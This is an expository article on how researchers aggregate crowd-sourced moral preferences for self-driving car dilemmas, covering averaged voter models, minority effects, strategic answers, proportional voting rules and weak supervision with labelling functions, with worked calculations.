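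Fourteen answers are too few to determine 23 weights, because many different sets of weights will usually fit one person's answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting step on simulated groups of 20 voters whose true weights they knew. With ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted weights led to the same group decision as the true weights in 84.3% of cases. This rose to 92.4% with 100 comparisons per voter. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, it was 74.6%.

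The authors accept that 14 comparisons may not be enough for truly accurate voter models, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out when they combine the voters. They also point to a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Many voters there answered up to 100 comparisons, and the fitted models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Random noise may well cancel out across a million people, but errors that many of the models share will not. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of kidney allocation, argues more generally that an aggregate can't represent a population if the models of the individuals are inaccurate.

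### Filling the gaps with other people's answers

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Richard Kim and colleagues get more information from each answer. They begin by replacing the characters with 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor", and use a table of ones and zeros to record which features each character has. A choice about a female doctor then also provides evidence about how the respondent values male doctors and female athletes.

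They also assume that people in the same group, such as a country, tend to have similar weights. The group has an average weight for each feature, and each member's weights vary around those averages. Statisticians call this model hierarchical because it has one level for the group and another for its members. It is also Bayesian, which means it starts with a range of plausible weights and updates that range as answers come in. The computer estimates the group's averages and each member's weights together.

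A simplified calculation shows how this helps when someone has given only a few answers. Suppose a group gives youth an average weight of 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 between members. One member's answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of −0.5, which is a mild preference for the old. But this estimate is uncertain, with a variance of 1. The best compromise weights each number by the inverse of its variance:

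(4 × 1.0 + 1 × −0.5) / (4 + 1) = 0.7

The model would treat this person as a little less favourable to the young than the rest of the group. If the person gave four times as many answers with the same pattern, the variance of their own estimate would fall to 0.25 and the compromise would drop to 0.25. The group has less influence on the result when a person gives more answers. Kim and colleagues need a more complicated calculation because their data are choices, but it weighs a person's answers against the group's in a similar way.

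The model also learns which weights are correlated. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that highly values infants to value pregnancy too. If the data show this pattern, the model will estimate a higher weight on pregnant women for someone who spares a baby, even if that person hasn't yet judged a dilemma that includes a pregnant woman.

The hierarchical model was tested on the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents. It was fitted to each person's first eight answers, in samples of 4 to 128 people, and then used to predict the other five. Three simpler models were tested for comparison. Two gave everyone the same weights, either for the original characters or for the abstract features. The third gave each person separate weights but ignored the group, so it did not improve as the sample grew. The hierarchical model's agreement rate rose with sample size, reaching roughly 75%.

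The 1,727 American respondents took longer to answer dilemmas in which the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%. A slow answer may therefore indicate a weak preference.

Kim and colleagues do not decide what a car should do when people's weights conflict. They see the averaging method of Noothigattu and colleagues as a natural complement to their work.

### From 1.3 million models to one

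A car with failed brakes has no time to evaluate 1.3 million voter models, so Noothigattu and colleagues combine them in advance by averaging the voters' weights for each feature. In an emergency, the car scores each outcome with the averaged weights and picks the highest-scoring one.

The authors justify averaging mathematically, on the grounds that it brings the combined model's utility for each outcome as close as possible to the average of the voters' utilities. They would have preferred a model that reproduced how the voters rank the outcomes, but found no straightforward way to calculate one.

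When there are three or more outcomes, reasonable voting rules can elect different winners from the same votes. Plurality counts only first choices. Borda count gives each outcome points for every outcome ranked below it. Copeland's rule counts how many others each outcome would beat head to head. In their main theorem, Noothigattu and colleagues avoid having to pick a rule by using a property they call swap-dominance.

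Outcome *a* swap-dominates outcome *b* if every ranking that puts *a* above *b* has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. A voting rule is swap-dominance efficient if, whenever *a* swap-dominates *b*, the rule never selects *b* without also selecting *a*. This requirement is weak, since any rule meets it that treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. All three rules above do so. The authors prove that in their model, an outcome swap-dominates every outcome with a lower score. The top-scoring outcome therefore wins or ties for first under any of these rules. With Borda count or Copeland's rule, the choice is also stable, meaning that removing a losing outcome doesn't change the winner.

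The theorem applies to an imaginary electorate generated from the averaged weights, so it does not guarantee that the real voters would elect the same outcome. It also adds little in the two-outcome dilemmas of the Moral Machine, where all three rules amount to a majority vote.

### When the average overrules the majority

An invented example shows how averaging can give a different result from a majority vote. Three voters care about how many people survive and whether the survivors were crossing legally. Outcome A saves two people who were crossing illegally, and outcome B saves one person who was crossing legally.

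| | Weight per person saved | Weight for crossing legally | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | A |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| Voter 3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 | B |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 | B |

Option A wins a majority vote by two to one, but B wins when the weights are averaged, because voter 3 prefers B much more strongly than the other two voters prefer A.

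Whether this is a flaw depends on what the weights measure. If they measure how much people care, there is a case for letting one strong preference outweigh two weak ones. But the model is fitted only to people's choices, so the weights measure how consistently people choose. By the formula above, Voter 3 would choose B about 97% of the time, while Voters 1 and 2 would each choose A only about 58% of the time. Someone who always applies one simple rule will have large weights and count for more than someone who cares just as much but finds the cases difficult.

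The accuracy test that Noothigattu and colleagues ran on the Moral Machine data would not detect this kind of disagreement. For each of 3,000 generated test cases, they compared the winner under the averaged weights with the winner found by drawing voters at random, drawing a ranking from each voter's own model, and applying Borda count to the rankings. The winners matched in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten. In the three-voter example, the rankings drawn from the voters' models would favour B about 60% of the time, because Voters 1 and 2 waver and Voter 3 hardly does. The test would therefore record a match, even though two of the three voters prefer A.

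The 98.2% figure measures how little is lost by replacing the individual models with their average, not how well the system predicts people's answers. Both methods rely on the same voter models, so an error in those models could affect both winners and go unnoticed. The authors couldn't check the system against the voters' real collective choice, which is unknown, but they could have held back some of each person's answers and tried to predict them, as Kim and colleagues did. The test also doesn't involve any moral standard. The authors conclude that their system can arguably make "credible" ethical decisions, but a high match between two summaries of the same models is not evidence of that.

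### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that averaging works against minorities when everyone's preferences are equally strong, although the three-voter example may suggest the reverse. They imagine a population of two groups, with everyone in a group sharing the same weights. All voters' sets of weights have the same overall magnitude, so nobody counts for more by being more consistent.

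Each list of weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle between two arrows shows how much the groups disagree. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, groups whose arrows are 90 degrees apart disagree about half of them. Groups at 180 degrees disagree about everything. Feffer and colleagues derive a simple formula for how often the minority gets its way in the disputed cases:

minority's share of disputes = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority)

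The table applies this formula to a minority that makes up 30% of the population.

| Angle between the groups | Share of dilemmas in dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and its share falls as the two groups disagree more. When their arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's shorter arrow mostly cancels against the majority's longer one, and the combined arrow points almost where the majority wanted.

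Averaging is still better for the minority than a separate vote on each dilemma, which the minority would lose every time. The case against averaging assumes that a group's influence should match its size. Feffer and colleagues also simplify a great deal by treating each group as unanimous and dilemmas as spread evenly in all directions. They argue that variation within groups would not remove the problem, but their percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for the Moral Machine's respondents.

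### Exaggerated answers

So far, everyone has answered honestly. Feffer and colleagues also ask what happens when people choose their answers to influence the result.

Suppose 70% of people care only about the number of lives saved and 30% care only about protecting pedestrians, so the two groups' weight vectors are 90 degrees apart. If everyone answers honestly, the average gives some weight to pedestrians. The majority can prevent this by pretending to favour passengers. If its members tilt their reported weights about 25 degrees away from pedestrians, the two groups' pedestrian weights cancel exactly, and the car considers only the number of lives saved. The majority then has the outcome it wants, and the minority can't improve its position by changing its own answers, so the result is a Nash equilibrium.

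Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority decides all disputed cases in every such equilibrium, provided that each group settles on one fixed answer. This is because whatever the minority reports, the majority can reply with an answer that puts the average exactly where it wants. The groups don't always reach an equilibrium, though. If they are nearly opposed and similar in size, at least one side always has a reason to change its answer. For a minority of 30% this happens at angles of about 155 degrees or more, and for a minority of 45% at about 125 degrees or more.

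Exaggeration on this scale requires people to know roughly how large each group is and what the average is. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group wouldn't need to coordinate, since each would gain from the same exaggeration. Feffer and colleagues also let people report their weights directly, while Moral Machine visitors could only choose between outcomes. Visitors to a research website have little reason to exaggerate strategically, so this probably doesn't affect existing data much. It would matter more if a government or manufacturer announced that the answers would control real cars.

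### Other ways to combine the answers

One possible remedy is to use the median of each weight instead of the average. No individual can then gain by lying, though a group acting together still can. But in the two-group population, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority would lose every dispute even if everyone answered honestly.

Another option is to pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences. A 30% minority then has a 30% chance of deciding, and nobody gains by lying, since anyone's answers might be the ones followed. Economists have known about this method for decades and mostly dislike it because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

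Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, keep the separate models and share out decisions over time. One of the rules they study, Proportional Approval Voting, gives each voter one point for the first decision they approve of, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, then picks the series of decisions with the highest total. If seven voters always disagree with three others, the rule gives the majority seven decisions out of ten and the minority three. A fourth decision for the minority would add only 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 points and take 7 × 1/7 = 1 point from the majority.

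One study tested several proportional voting rules on Moral Machine data. Because individuals had answered so few dilemmas, the researchers fitted one model for each of 197 countries and treated each country as a voter. They also trained a single model on 100 answers from every country. In 100 rounds, each with 100 possible outcomes, the single model made the same choice as a simple vote among the countries 84% of the time. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries. Training on equal amounts of data from each country therefore did not give each country an equal say. However, the researchers chose outcomes on which countries disagreed, because the countries' preferences on random outcomes were very similar, so the experiment does not show how common such conflicts are.

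Proportional rules also have drawbacks. Chandak and colleagues note that none can fully guard against strategic answers. Proportional Approval Voting also requires all the dilemmas in advance, although another of their rules, Sequential Phragmén, can decide them one at a time. For cars, a proportional rule could make two identical crashes end differently because one group of voters had already gotten its preferred outcome in an earlier decision. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) observes that methods of this kind typically allow a different decision rule at each step and often keep a record of earlier rounds. It proposes a linear ranking rule for making proportional decisions over a sequence.

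Researchers could also skip the individual models and fit one set of weights to everyone's comparisons, as developers of language models commonly do. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that the standard methods can rank outcome *b* above outcome *a* even when every voter prefers *a*. The weights that best fit large disagreements elsewhere in the data can get a small unanimous preference wrong. Averaging individual weights avoids this failure if the weights are accurate, because an outcome that scores higher with every voter must also score higher on average.

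Ge and colleagues propose a rule that respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority's ranking whenever a single set of weights can produce it. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the feasible outcome with the most head-to-head majority wins. It would choose A in the three-voter example, but in the two-group population it would always follow the majority, so it does not help the minority.

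Sometimes no set of weights can produce the ranking people want. If three outcomes differ only in the age of the survivor, a single weight for age can rank the youngest or the oldest first, but never the middle one. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, address this by letting each option's score depart slightly from the weighted formula. These corrections don't help with options that were not in the training data, which are the kind a car would face. They therefore also look for weights that, without corrections, violate as few majority and unanimous preferences as possible. On one set of real preference data, this reduced violations by 16% compared with the usual method.

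A better formula for combining answers can't recover information that the survey never collected. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that many ways of combining moral preferences can violate even a unanimous preference if they ignore the context in which people gave their answers. It compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better voting mechanism alone can reconcile conflicting values, and suggest also giving people a chance to debate them. The kidney-allocation study supports this, since its interviews revealed aspects of people's moral reasoning that surveys often miss. It suggests combining such discussions with citizens' assemblies.

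## Writing heuristics as labelling functions

Weak supervision starts from rules, whereas the methods described so far start from people's answers to individual dilemmas. Someone who would always save the larger group can state that rule once, and a computer can apply it to a million dilemmas. Every rule gives wrong answers in some cases and no answer in others, so researchers collect many rules, run them on every case and combine the results into labels for training a model.

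In *Data Programming* (2016), Ratner, De Sa and colleagues proposed that specialists write short programs, called labelling functions, instead of labelling examples by hand. They designed the method for fields such as medical imaging, where a model may need tens of thousands of labelled examples that only specialists can supply. In *Snorkel* (2017), Ratner, Bach and colleagues turned the proposal into free software of the same name, which Steed and Williams later used for driving dilemmas.

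### Five steps from rules to a trained model

Steed and Williams wanted people affected by a system to have a say in its design without having to label thousands of comparisons. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Each participant states a few rules in plain language or pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and, if possible, ranks them by how strongly they believe in them.
2. Researchers write each rule as a function and revise it with the participant until it expresses what the participant meant.
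3. A computer runs every function on a set of pairwise comparisons. For each comparison, a function returns a candidate label or abstains.
4. The researchers combine the candidate labels for each comparison into one, by majority vote or with a statistical model. If participants have ranked their rules, popular rules can count for more.
5. They train a classifier, a model that picks one of the two outcomes, on the combined labels.

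The last step is useful because a classifier can label examples on which every function abstains. Ratner and colleagues wrote 33 functions to find sentences in medical papers that link a chemical to a disease. All 33 abstained on a sentence about a muscle disease that appeared after a patient received magnesium, but a neural network trained on the labels for other sentences classified it correctly.

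Steed and Williams tested their procedure on Moral Machine data without asking participants to state their rules. They wrote 16 functions themselves, based on the preferences that Awad and colleagues had already estimated, and assumed that respondents would have stated similar rules. They also debugged the functions on a set of real responses. The procedure needs few or no hand-made labels in principle, but in this test the researchers relied on millions of crowd answers to decide which rules to write. The resulting classifier agreed with respondents about three percentage points less often than one trained on respondents' own choices.

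### One rule as code

Here is "save more lives" as a labelling function:

```
save_more_lives(dilemma):
    stay   = number of humans who survive if the car stays on course
    swerve = number of humans who survive if the car swerves
    if stay > swerve:  return STAY
    if swerve > stay:  return SWERVE
    return ABSTAIN
```

In the brake-failure dilemma with a baby and a cat on each side, four people survive if the car stays on course and three if it swerves, so the function returns STAY.

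Even a rule this simple requires choices that the English version doesn't specify. This function counts only humans, as does the version in Steed and Williams's slides, so it also votes when the choice is between five people and five dogs, a case meant to test a different preference. A function that counted all characters would abstain there. The programmer also has to decide how to handle ties. Steed and Williams's version picks the larger number with the argmax command, which in common Python libraries returns the first item when two are equal. Relying on that behaviour would turn every tie into a vote for the same action.

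Abstaining lets someone write a rule that is reliable in a few cases without guessing in the rest. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of searching television news for interviews with Bernie Sanders. His name in the captions is a good sign of an interview, but its absence means little, because presenters rarely repeat a guest's name after the introduction. A labelling function that checks for his name should therefore vote "yes" when it appears and abstain otherwise. Similarly, a function based on the rule "do not hit pedestrians who are crossing legally" should abstain at a crossing with no signal, because a missing signal doesn't show that the pedestrians are crossing illegally.

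A function's coverage is the share of dilemmas on which it votes rather than abstains. A Moral Machine session has 13 dilemmas, and the eight about age, gender, fitness and social status always have equal numbers of people on both sides. "Save more lives" abstains on those eight and can vote on at most the other five, so its coverage is no more than 38%. Researchers measure accuracy only on the dilemmas where a function votes, so a function can be very accurate and still label very few dilemmas.

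### Counting votes and weighing them

Suppose a car can save a boy who is its passenger (outcome A) or an elderly man who is crossing on a green light (outcome B). Three functions vote:

| Function | Vote | Illustrative accuracy | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save the younger | A | 0.745 | 1.07 |
| Save people crossing legally | B | 0.675 | 0.73 |
| Save pedestrians over passengers | B | 0.55 | 0.20 |

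A majority vote results in B by two to one. It gives all three functions equal weight, although the pedestrian rule is hardly more accurate than chance.

A label model estimates how accurate each function is and gives the more accurate ones more weight. If the functions make their errors independently, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that the function is right:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

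The age rule then gives A a weight of 1.07. The other two give B a total of 0.93, so A wins.

The same result follows from multiplying probabilities. If A is the true answer, the age rule is right and the other two are wrong, with probability 0.745 × 0.325 × 0.45 = 0.109. If B is the true answer, the probability of these votes is 0.255 × 0.675 × 0.55 = 0.095. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 0.109 / (0.109 + 0.095), or about 53.5%. A label model can pass this probability to the classifier instead of a plain "A", so that a near tie influences training less than a clear case.

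The accuracies here are illustrative, taken from the shares in the earlier table of average effects in the Moral Machine data. According to their supplement, Awad and colleagues measured the effect of crossing legally only between two groups of pedestrians, and the preference for pedestrians over passengers only where there was no signal. Neither figure strictly applies to a choice between a passenger and a pedestrian crossing on a green light. The result is also fragile, since B would win if the age rule's accuracy were below about 0.72.

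Steed and Williams used a simple majority vote in their study. They used weights only to break ties, and estimated them with the model from *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017). With only these three functions, their method would give the dilemma the label B.

How much the choice of method matters depends on how often the functions conflict. Weights can change few labels when most cases get one vote or none, and a plain majority is nearly always right when each case gets many votes from functions that are right more often than not. Ratner and colleagues expect weighting to help most between these extremes. In five text and medical applications, their label model was 0.1 to 7 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote.

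### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The label model calculates the weights from each function's accuracy. Nobody has labelled the dilemmas, so it estimates the accuracies from how often the functions agree with each other.

Fu and colleagues solve this for three functions at a time. They put accuracy on a scale where −1 means always wrong, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means always right. An ordinary accuracy of 0.745 becomes 2 × 0.745 − 1 = 0.49. Here *a* is the age rule's scaled accuracy, *l* is the legality rule's and *p* is the pedestrian rule's.

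Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the share of dilemmas on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their scaled accuracies. Suppose that all three functions vote on a large set of dilemmas with these results:

| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age and legality | 58.575% | 41.425% | *a* × *l* = 0.1715 |
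| Age and pedestrian | 52.45% | 47.55% | *a* × *p* = 0.049 |
| Legality and pedestrian | 51.75% | 48.25% | *l* × *p* = 0.035 |

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the age rule:

*a*² = (0.1715 × 0.049) / 0.035 = 0.2401

So *a* is 0.49, which corresponds to an ordinary accuracy of 0.745. The same steps give 0.675 for the legality rule and 0.55 for the pedestrian rule. With more than three functions, Fu and colleagues repeat the calculation for every suitable group of three and take the average or the median. The original method in *Data Programming* instead searches for the accuracies and coverages that make all the observed votes most probable.

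The square root of 0.2401 could also be −0.49. Functions with accuracies of 0.255, 0.325 and 0.45 would agree with each other exactly as often as the three above. We can't tell from the data whether the rules are mostly good or mostly bad, so the method assumes that the functions are better than chance on average. For moral rules, this means assuming that the people who wrote them were mostly right.

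The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend here. It means that, given the true answer, one function being wrong doesn't make another more or less likely to be wrong. But in the Moral Machine, only pedestrians can cross legally or illegally, so the legality rule and the pedestrian rule must vote the same way whenever passengers face pedestrians with a green light.

A small overlap can change the label. Suppose it raises the agreement between these two rules from 51.75% to 52.5% and the other two rows stay the same. The estimated accuracy of the age rule falls to about 0.705, while the estimates for the legality and pedestrian rules rise to about 0.709 and 0.56. In the worked dilemma, B now wins by 1.13 to 0.87. A model that allowed for the overlap would shift the result towards A instead. If the pedestrian rule adds no information once the legality rule's vote is counted, A wins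 by 1.07 to 0.73.

Bach and colleagues developed a way to detect such overlaps from the votes alone, because the people who write functions often can't predict them. Their method can check 100 functions in about 15 seconds, but it needs enough of them to be better than chance.

The mathematical guarantees for weak supervision depend on further conditions. In *Data Programming*, Ratner and colleagues assume that the votes contain all the information in a case that bears on its true label. A set of driving rules that never mentions pregnancy would break this condition if pregnancy matters. Their main theorem also assumes that each function is right 80% to 90% of the time when it votes, which they say roughly matches their experience. All three illustrative accuracies above are below 80%.

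### What the hidden label stands for

Statisticians call the true label in these models a latent variable because they infer it rather than observe it. In many applications, they could check it. Wheng (2019), in *Utilizing Weak Supervision to Infer Complex Objects in Autonomous Driving Data*, combined rules about the positions of people and bicycles to find cyclists in road images. The result scored 96.8 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed cyclists and false alarms. The score is meaningful because anyone can see whether an image shows a cyclist.

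Nobody can check the answer to a driving dilemma in this way. The label model estimates the answer on which the labelling functions tend to agree, so it would produce one even if no right answer existed.

Ratner and colleagues give an extreme case of how wrong the estimated accuracies can be when a model assumes independence. Five functions always vote the same way and are right half the time. Another five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent gives the first group an accuracy of 100% and the second an accuracy of 50%, because if five independent functions never disagreed, the most likely explanation would be that all of them were always correct.

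Something similar could happen with moral rules. A designer who writes "save babies", "save children" and "save whoever has longest to live" has stated nearly the same preference three times. The model may treat their agreement as evidence that all three are accurate. Detecting overlaps can correct for near copies, but a bias shared by all the rule writers will look like consensus.

A label's meaning therefore depends on where the rules came from. Steed and Williams took their rules from Moral Machine results, so their combined labels are best read as forecasts of what respondents would choose. Rules from a group of ethicists would instead produce an estimate of what those ethicists agree on.

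### Can experts write the functions?

Steed and Williams cite a two-day workshop at which Ratner and colleagues taught 15 researchers with backgrounds in fields such as bioinformatics to write labelling functions. All could program in Python, but 40% had little or no machine learning experience. After instruction, they had two and a half hours to write functions that identify married couples in news articles. One declined to write any, which left 14 participants to score.

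They wrote a median of ten functions each, typically two lines long. Models trained on their labels had an average F1 score of 30.4. Models trained on 2,500 labels from Mechanical Turk workers, or about seven hours of labelling, averaged 20.9. Eight of the 14 participants matched or beat the hand-labelled models. Participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, and the organisers' own functions scored 54.2. The journal version of *Snorkel* attributes the lowest scores mainly to a lack of rules for recognising pairs of people who are not married.

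The workshop is good evidence that people who can program learn the technique quickly, but weaker evidence that expertise produces better rules. Steed and Williams describe the task as a bioinformatics problem, but it concerned who is married to whom, and biomedical researchers have no special knowledge of that. Participants could also test their functions on a small set of labelled examples. An ethicist writing rules for crashes has no such set, and testing the rules on crowd answers may lead the ethicist to adjust them to fit the crowd.

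Writing labelling functions now takes less programming skill. Babble Labble, an extension of Snorkel, turns plain-language explanations into labelling functions. *DALL* (2026) combines labelling functions with language models and with active learning, in which software selects the most useful examples for a person to label.

### Ethicists, lawyers and affected users

An ethicist might leave out rules that the crowd would include. Someone who accepted the German ethics commission's ban on distinctions by age would not write "save the younger". Without that function, both ways of combining the votes pick B in the worked dilemma. But leaving out the rule doesn't stop the classifier from using age. Its inputs still include the number of young and old people on each side, and it could learn to favour one group if the other functions' votes correlate with age. To enforce the ban, the designer would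 also have to remove age from the data and check for features that stand in for it.

Another problem is that a vote among several ethicists' labelling functions can mix two kinds of aggregation. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which includes weighing different values, from social aggregation, which combines different people's views. If one ethicist writes ten functions and another writes two, the first has five times as many votes unless someone adjusts the weights.

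A lawyer's rules can be hard to code even though they are already written down. Robohub describes an experiment in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits, using records of an actual drive. Speeding is a strict liability offence, so a driver's reasons don't matter, and the Uehiro Centre in Oxford notes that comparing the car's speed with the limit should therefore be straightforward. But even this simple law raised unexpected questions. "Crossing legally" would raise some too. In the Moral Machine it is a number in a column, but on a real road a pedestrian may step out on green and still be crossing when the light turns red.

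Lawyers also need to stay involved after they have stated the rule. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legal texts, reports that lawyers in French government agencies write a detailed description of a law and programmers then code from that description, often without looking at the law itself. It recommends that lawyers and programmers work side by side on a document that contains both the legal text and the code. Steed and Williams's second step similarly keeps participants involved by having them help revise the functions.

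Affected users may find rules a natural way to explain their choices. In the 20 interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, participants cited heuristics that simplified decisions about kidney patients. But some changed their minds or lacked confidence in their decisions, and a labelling function does not record such changes or doubts.

Turning a user's rules into votes can also change the rules' meaning. Steed and Williams applied their method to a survey in which 289 people chose between kidney patients and explained how they had decided. One respondent always chose the younger patient, and considered drinking only if both were the same age. Steed and Williams converted such rankings into average scores and used these to weight the rules. The weights were 3.42 for choosing the younger patient, 2.71 for the one who drinks less and 2.10 for the one with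 no other health problems. Steed and Williams rescaled the weights before voting, but the last two together still outweigh the first. If the older patient drinks less and has no other health problems, while the younger one drinks more and has some, the weighted vote gives the kidney to the older patient, whom this respondent would never have chosen.

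## How closely heuristic labels match the crowd

In their vehicle test, Steed and Williams found that a classifier trained only on heuristic labels agreed with Moral Machine respondents on 66.8% of dilemmas, compared with 69.8% for the same classifier trained on respondents' own choices. They conclude that heuristics perform comparably to crowdsourcing. But the small gap is hard to interpret without knowing how good the second classifier was and how predictable the respondents are.

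### The vehicle test

Steed and Williams kept only the answers from complete 13-dilemma sessions, and report 1,544,920 decisions from 51,211 respondents. These numbers are hard to reconcile, since one session per respondent would give only 665,743 decisions. The reported total may include repeat sessions, or it may count each dilemma twice because each takes up two lines in the published file. They used fewer dilemmas for the models, with 424,419 for training, 106,105 for checking the individual heuristics and another 106,105 for the final test.

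The 16 heuristics included "save doctors" and "do not hit the pedestrians if they are crossing legally". Steed and Williams combined the heuristics' votes into labels and used them to train a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote on the answer. They trained an identical forest on respondents' recorded choices (the crowd labels). Those choices were evenly balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. The forest trained on heuristic labels beat guessing by 16.8 percentage points and the one trained on crowd labels by 19.8, so the heuristic labels gave about 85% of the improvement that the crowd labels did.

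Steed and Williams also cite the roughly 75% that Richard Kim and colleagues reached with the hierarchical model in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. That figure isn't directly comparable with the random forest's. The hierarchical model was trained on some of each person's answers, so it could predict opposite answers to the same dilemma for two people. The random forest has no information about the respondent, so it has to predict the same answer for everyone. The hierarchical model was also trained on data from far fewer people.

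Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) found in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* that neural networks can outperform a hierarchical model when its assumptions don't fit the population. They used simulated respondents, so their result doesn't provide an agreement rate for real ones.

### The highest possible agreement rate

Suppose 90% of respondents swerve in one dilemma and 60% swerve in another. A model that gives one answer per dilemma does best by siding with the majority both times, and it still disagrees with 10% of people in the first case and 40% in the second. If equally many people answered both, the model cannot score above 75%. In general,

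highest agreement rate = average of max(p, 1 − p)

where p is the share of respondents who swerve in a dilemma, and dilemmas with more answers count for more.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, estimated this ceiling from 15,226,477 Moral Machine answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Using the majority answer to each dilemma gave an agreement rate of 80.4%.

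That figure is too high because it uses the same answers to determine the majority and to measure agreement with it. A dilemma with a single answer always counts as 100% agreement. When the public is evenly divided, two answers per dilemma produce an average majority share of 75%, although the true ceiling is 50%. Agrawal and colleagues tested their models on dilemmas they had kept out of training, and the best ones reached 76.8%. The ceiling for these pedestrian dilemmas therefore lies between 76.8% and 80.4%.

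The forest trained on crowd labels probably fell well short of the accuracy the data allow. Steed and Williams's data also included passengers, which could change the ceiling, but passengers would have to make people much less predictable to lower it to 69.8%. "Nearly as good as full supervision" is therefore less impressive, since the heuristics would trail a benchmark of 76% by nine points instead of three.

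One probable cause is the depth of the forest's trees, which Steed and Williams did not limit. Deep trees tend to memorise individual answers, including the ones that go against the majority. This hurts the heuristic version less, because the heuristics always give identical dilemmas the same label. A better classifier would therefore probably widen the gap.

Missing data may have lowered both scores. About 140,000 dilemmas lacked a value for at least one feature, and Steed and Williams filled the gaps with the median. If they used all of these dilemmas, more than a fifth of their cases had filled-in values. If, for example, the median number of pregnant characters is zero, a dilemma missing that number is treated as having none, even though the person who made the choice may have seen one.

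The 17 character counts also discard information. An old woman with a male doctor produces the same counts as an old man with a female doctor, and dogs and cats both become "non-human". This limits what a model can learn from crowd answers but has little effect on the heuristics, which refer only to broad attributes.

### What the published effects predict

The average effects (AMCEs) that Awad and colleagues published can be used to forecast each heuristic's accuracy. When two groups differ in an attribute with effect d, the rates at which respondents spare them add up to 1 and differ by d, so respondents spare the favoured group (1 + d)/2 of the time. A rule that always spares that group has the same accuracy, while a rule that always spares the other group has accuracy (1 − d)/2. The 74.5% for age in the earlier table of effects is thus the forecast accuracy of "spare the younger". These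 forecasts are approximate because Awad and colleagues reweight the situations when they calculate an effect, whereas an agreement rate counts each situation as often as it occurs.

Results for single dilemmas offer a rough check. An earlier study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), lists five dilemmas about age. Respondents spared a boy over a man 88.7% of the time and a woman over an old woman 74.4% of the time. In the three dilemmas where a child was crossing illegally and an old person legally, they spared the child 65.0%, 66.3% and 73.2% of the time. The five figures average 73.5%, against a forecast of 74.5%. Some of this closeness is luck, since Agrawal and colleagues picked these dilemmas because a simple model had got them wrong. The spread is more informative, because it shows that the same rule can match the choices of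 nearly nine respondents in ten in one dilemma and fewer than two in three in another.

The formula can also forecast the result of the whole vehicle test. Twelve of a session's 13 dilemmas test one of six character attributes, two for each. If a system labels each of these 12 using only the rule for its attribute, its forecast accuracy averages 68.4%, ranging from 79% for species to 56% for gender. Treating the remaining dilemma, which is random, as a coin toss lowers the average to 67.0%.

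Steed and Williams obtained 66.8%. The close match is partly a coincidence. Their system also had rules about crossing signals and passengers, and the published status effect compares only executives with homeless people. Still, anyone with the list of effects could have forecast the result to within a few points before writing any code.

### Crowd answers in the rules

The forecast works because Steed and Williams based their rules on Awad and colleagues' estimates of the crowd's preferences, without consulting experts or users. The people in the test had also contributed to those estimates, so the rules were partly derived from the answers they were meant to predict.

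The researchers learned from the crowd which attributes matter to it and in which direction. This isn't overfitting in the usual sense, because sixteen rules can't store 106,105 answers and one person has almost no influence on a worldwide average.

Knowing the direction of each crowd preference probably did little to improve the heuristic labels. Strong preferences are easy to guess, since few people would expect the crowd to prefer pets to humans. Guessing a weak preference wrong has a limited effect on accuracy. For example, "spare passengers over pedestrians" would be right 45% of the time instead of 55%.

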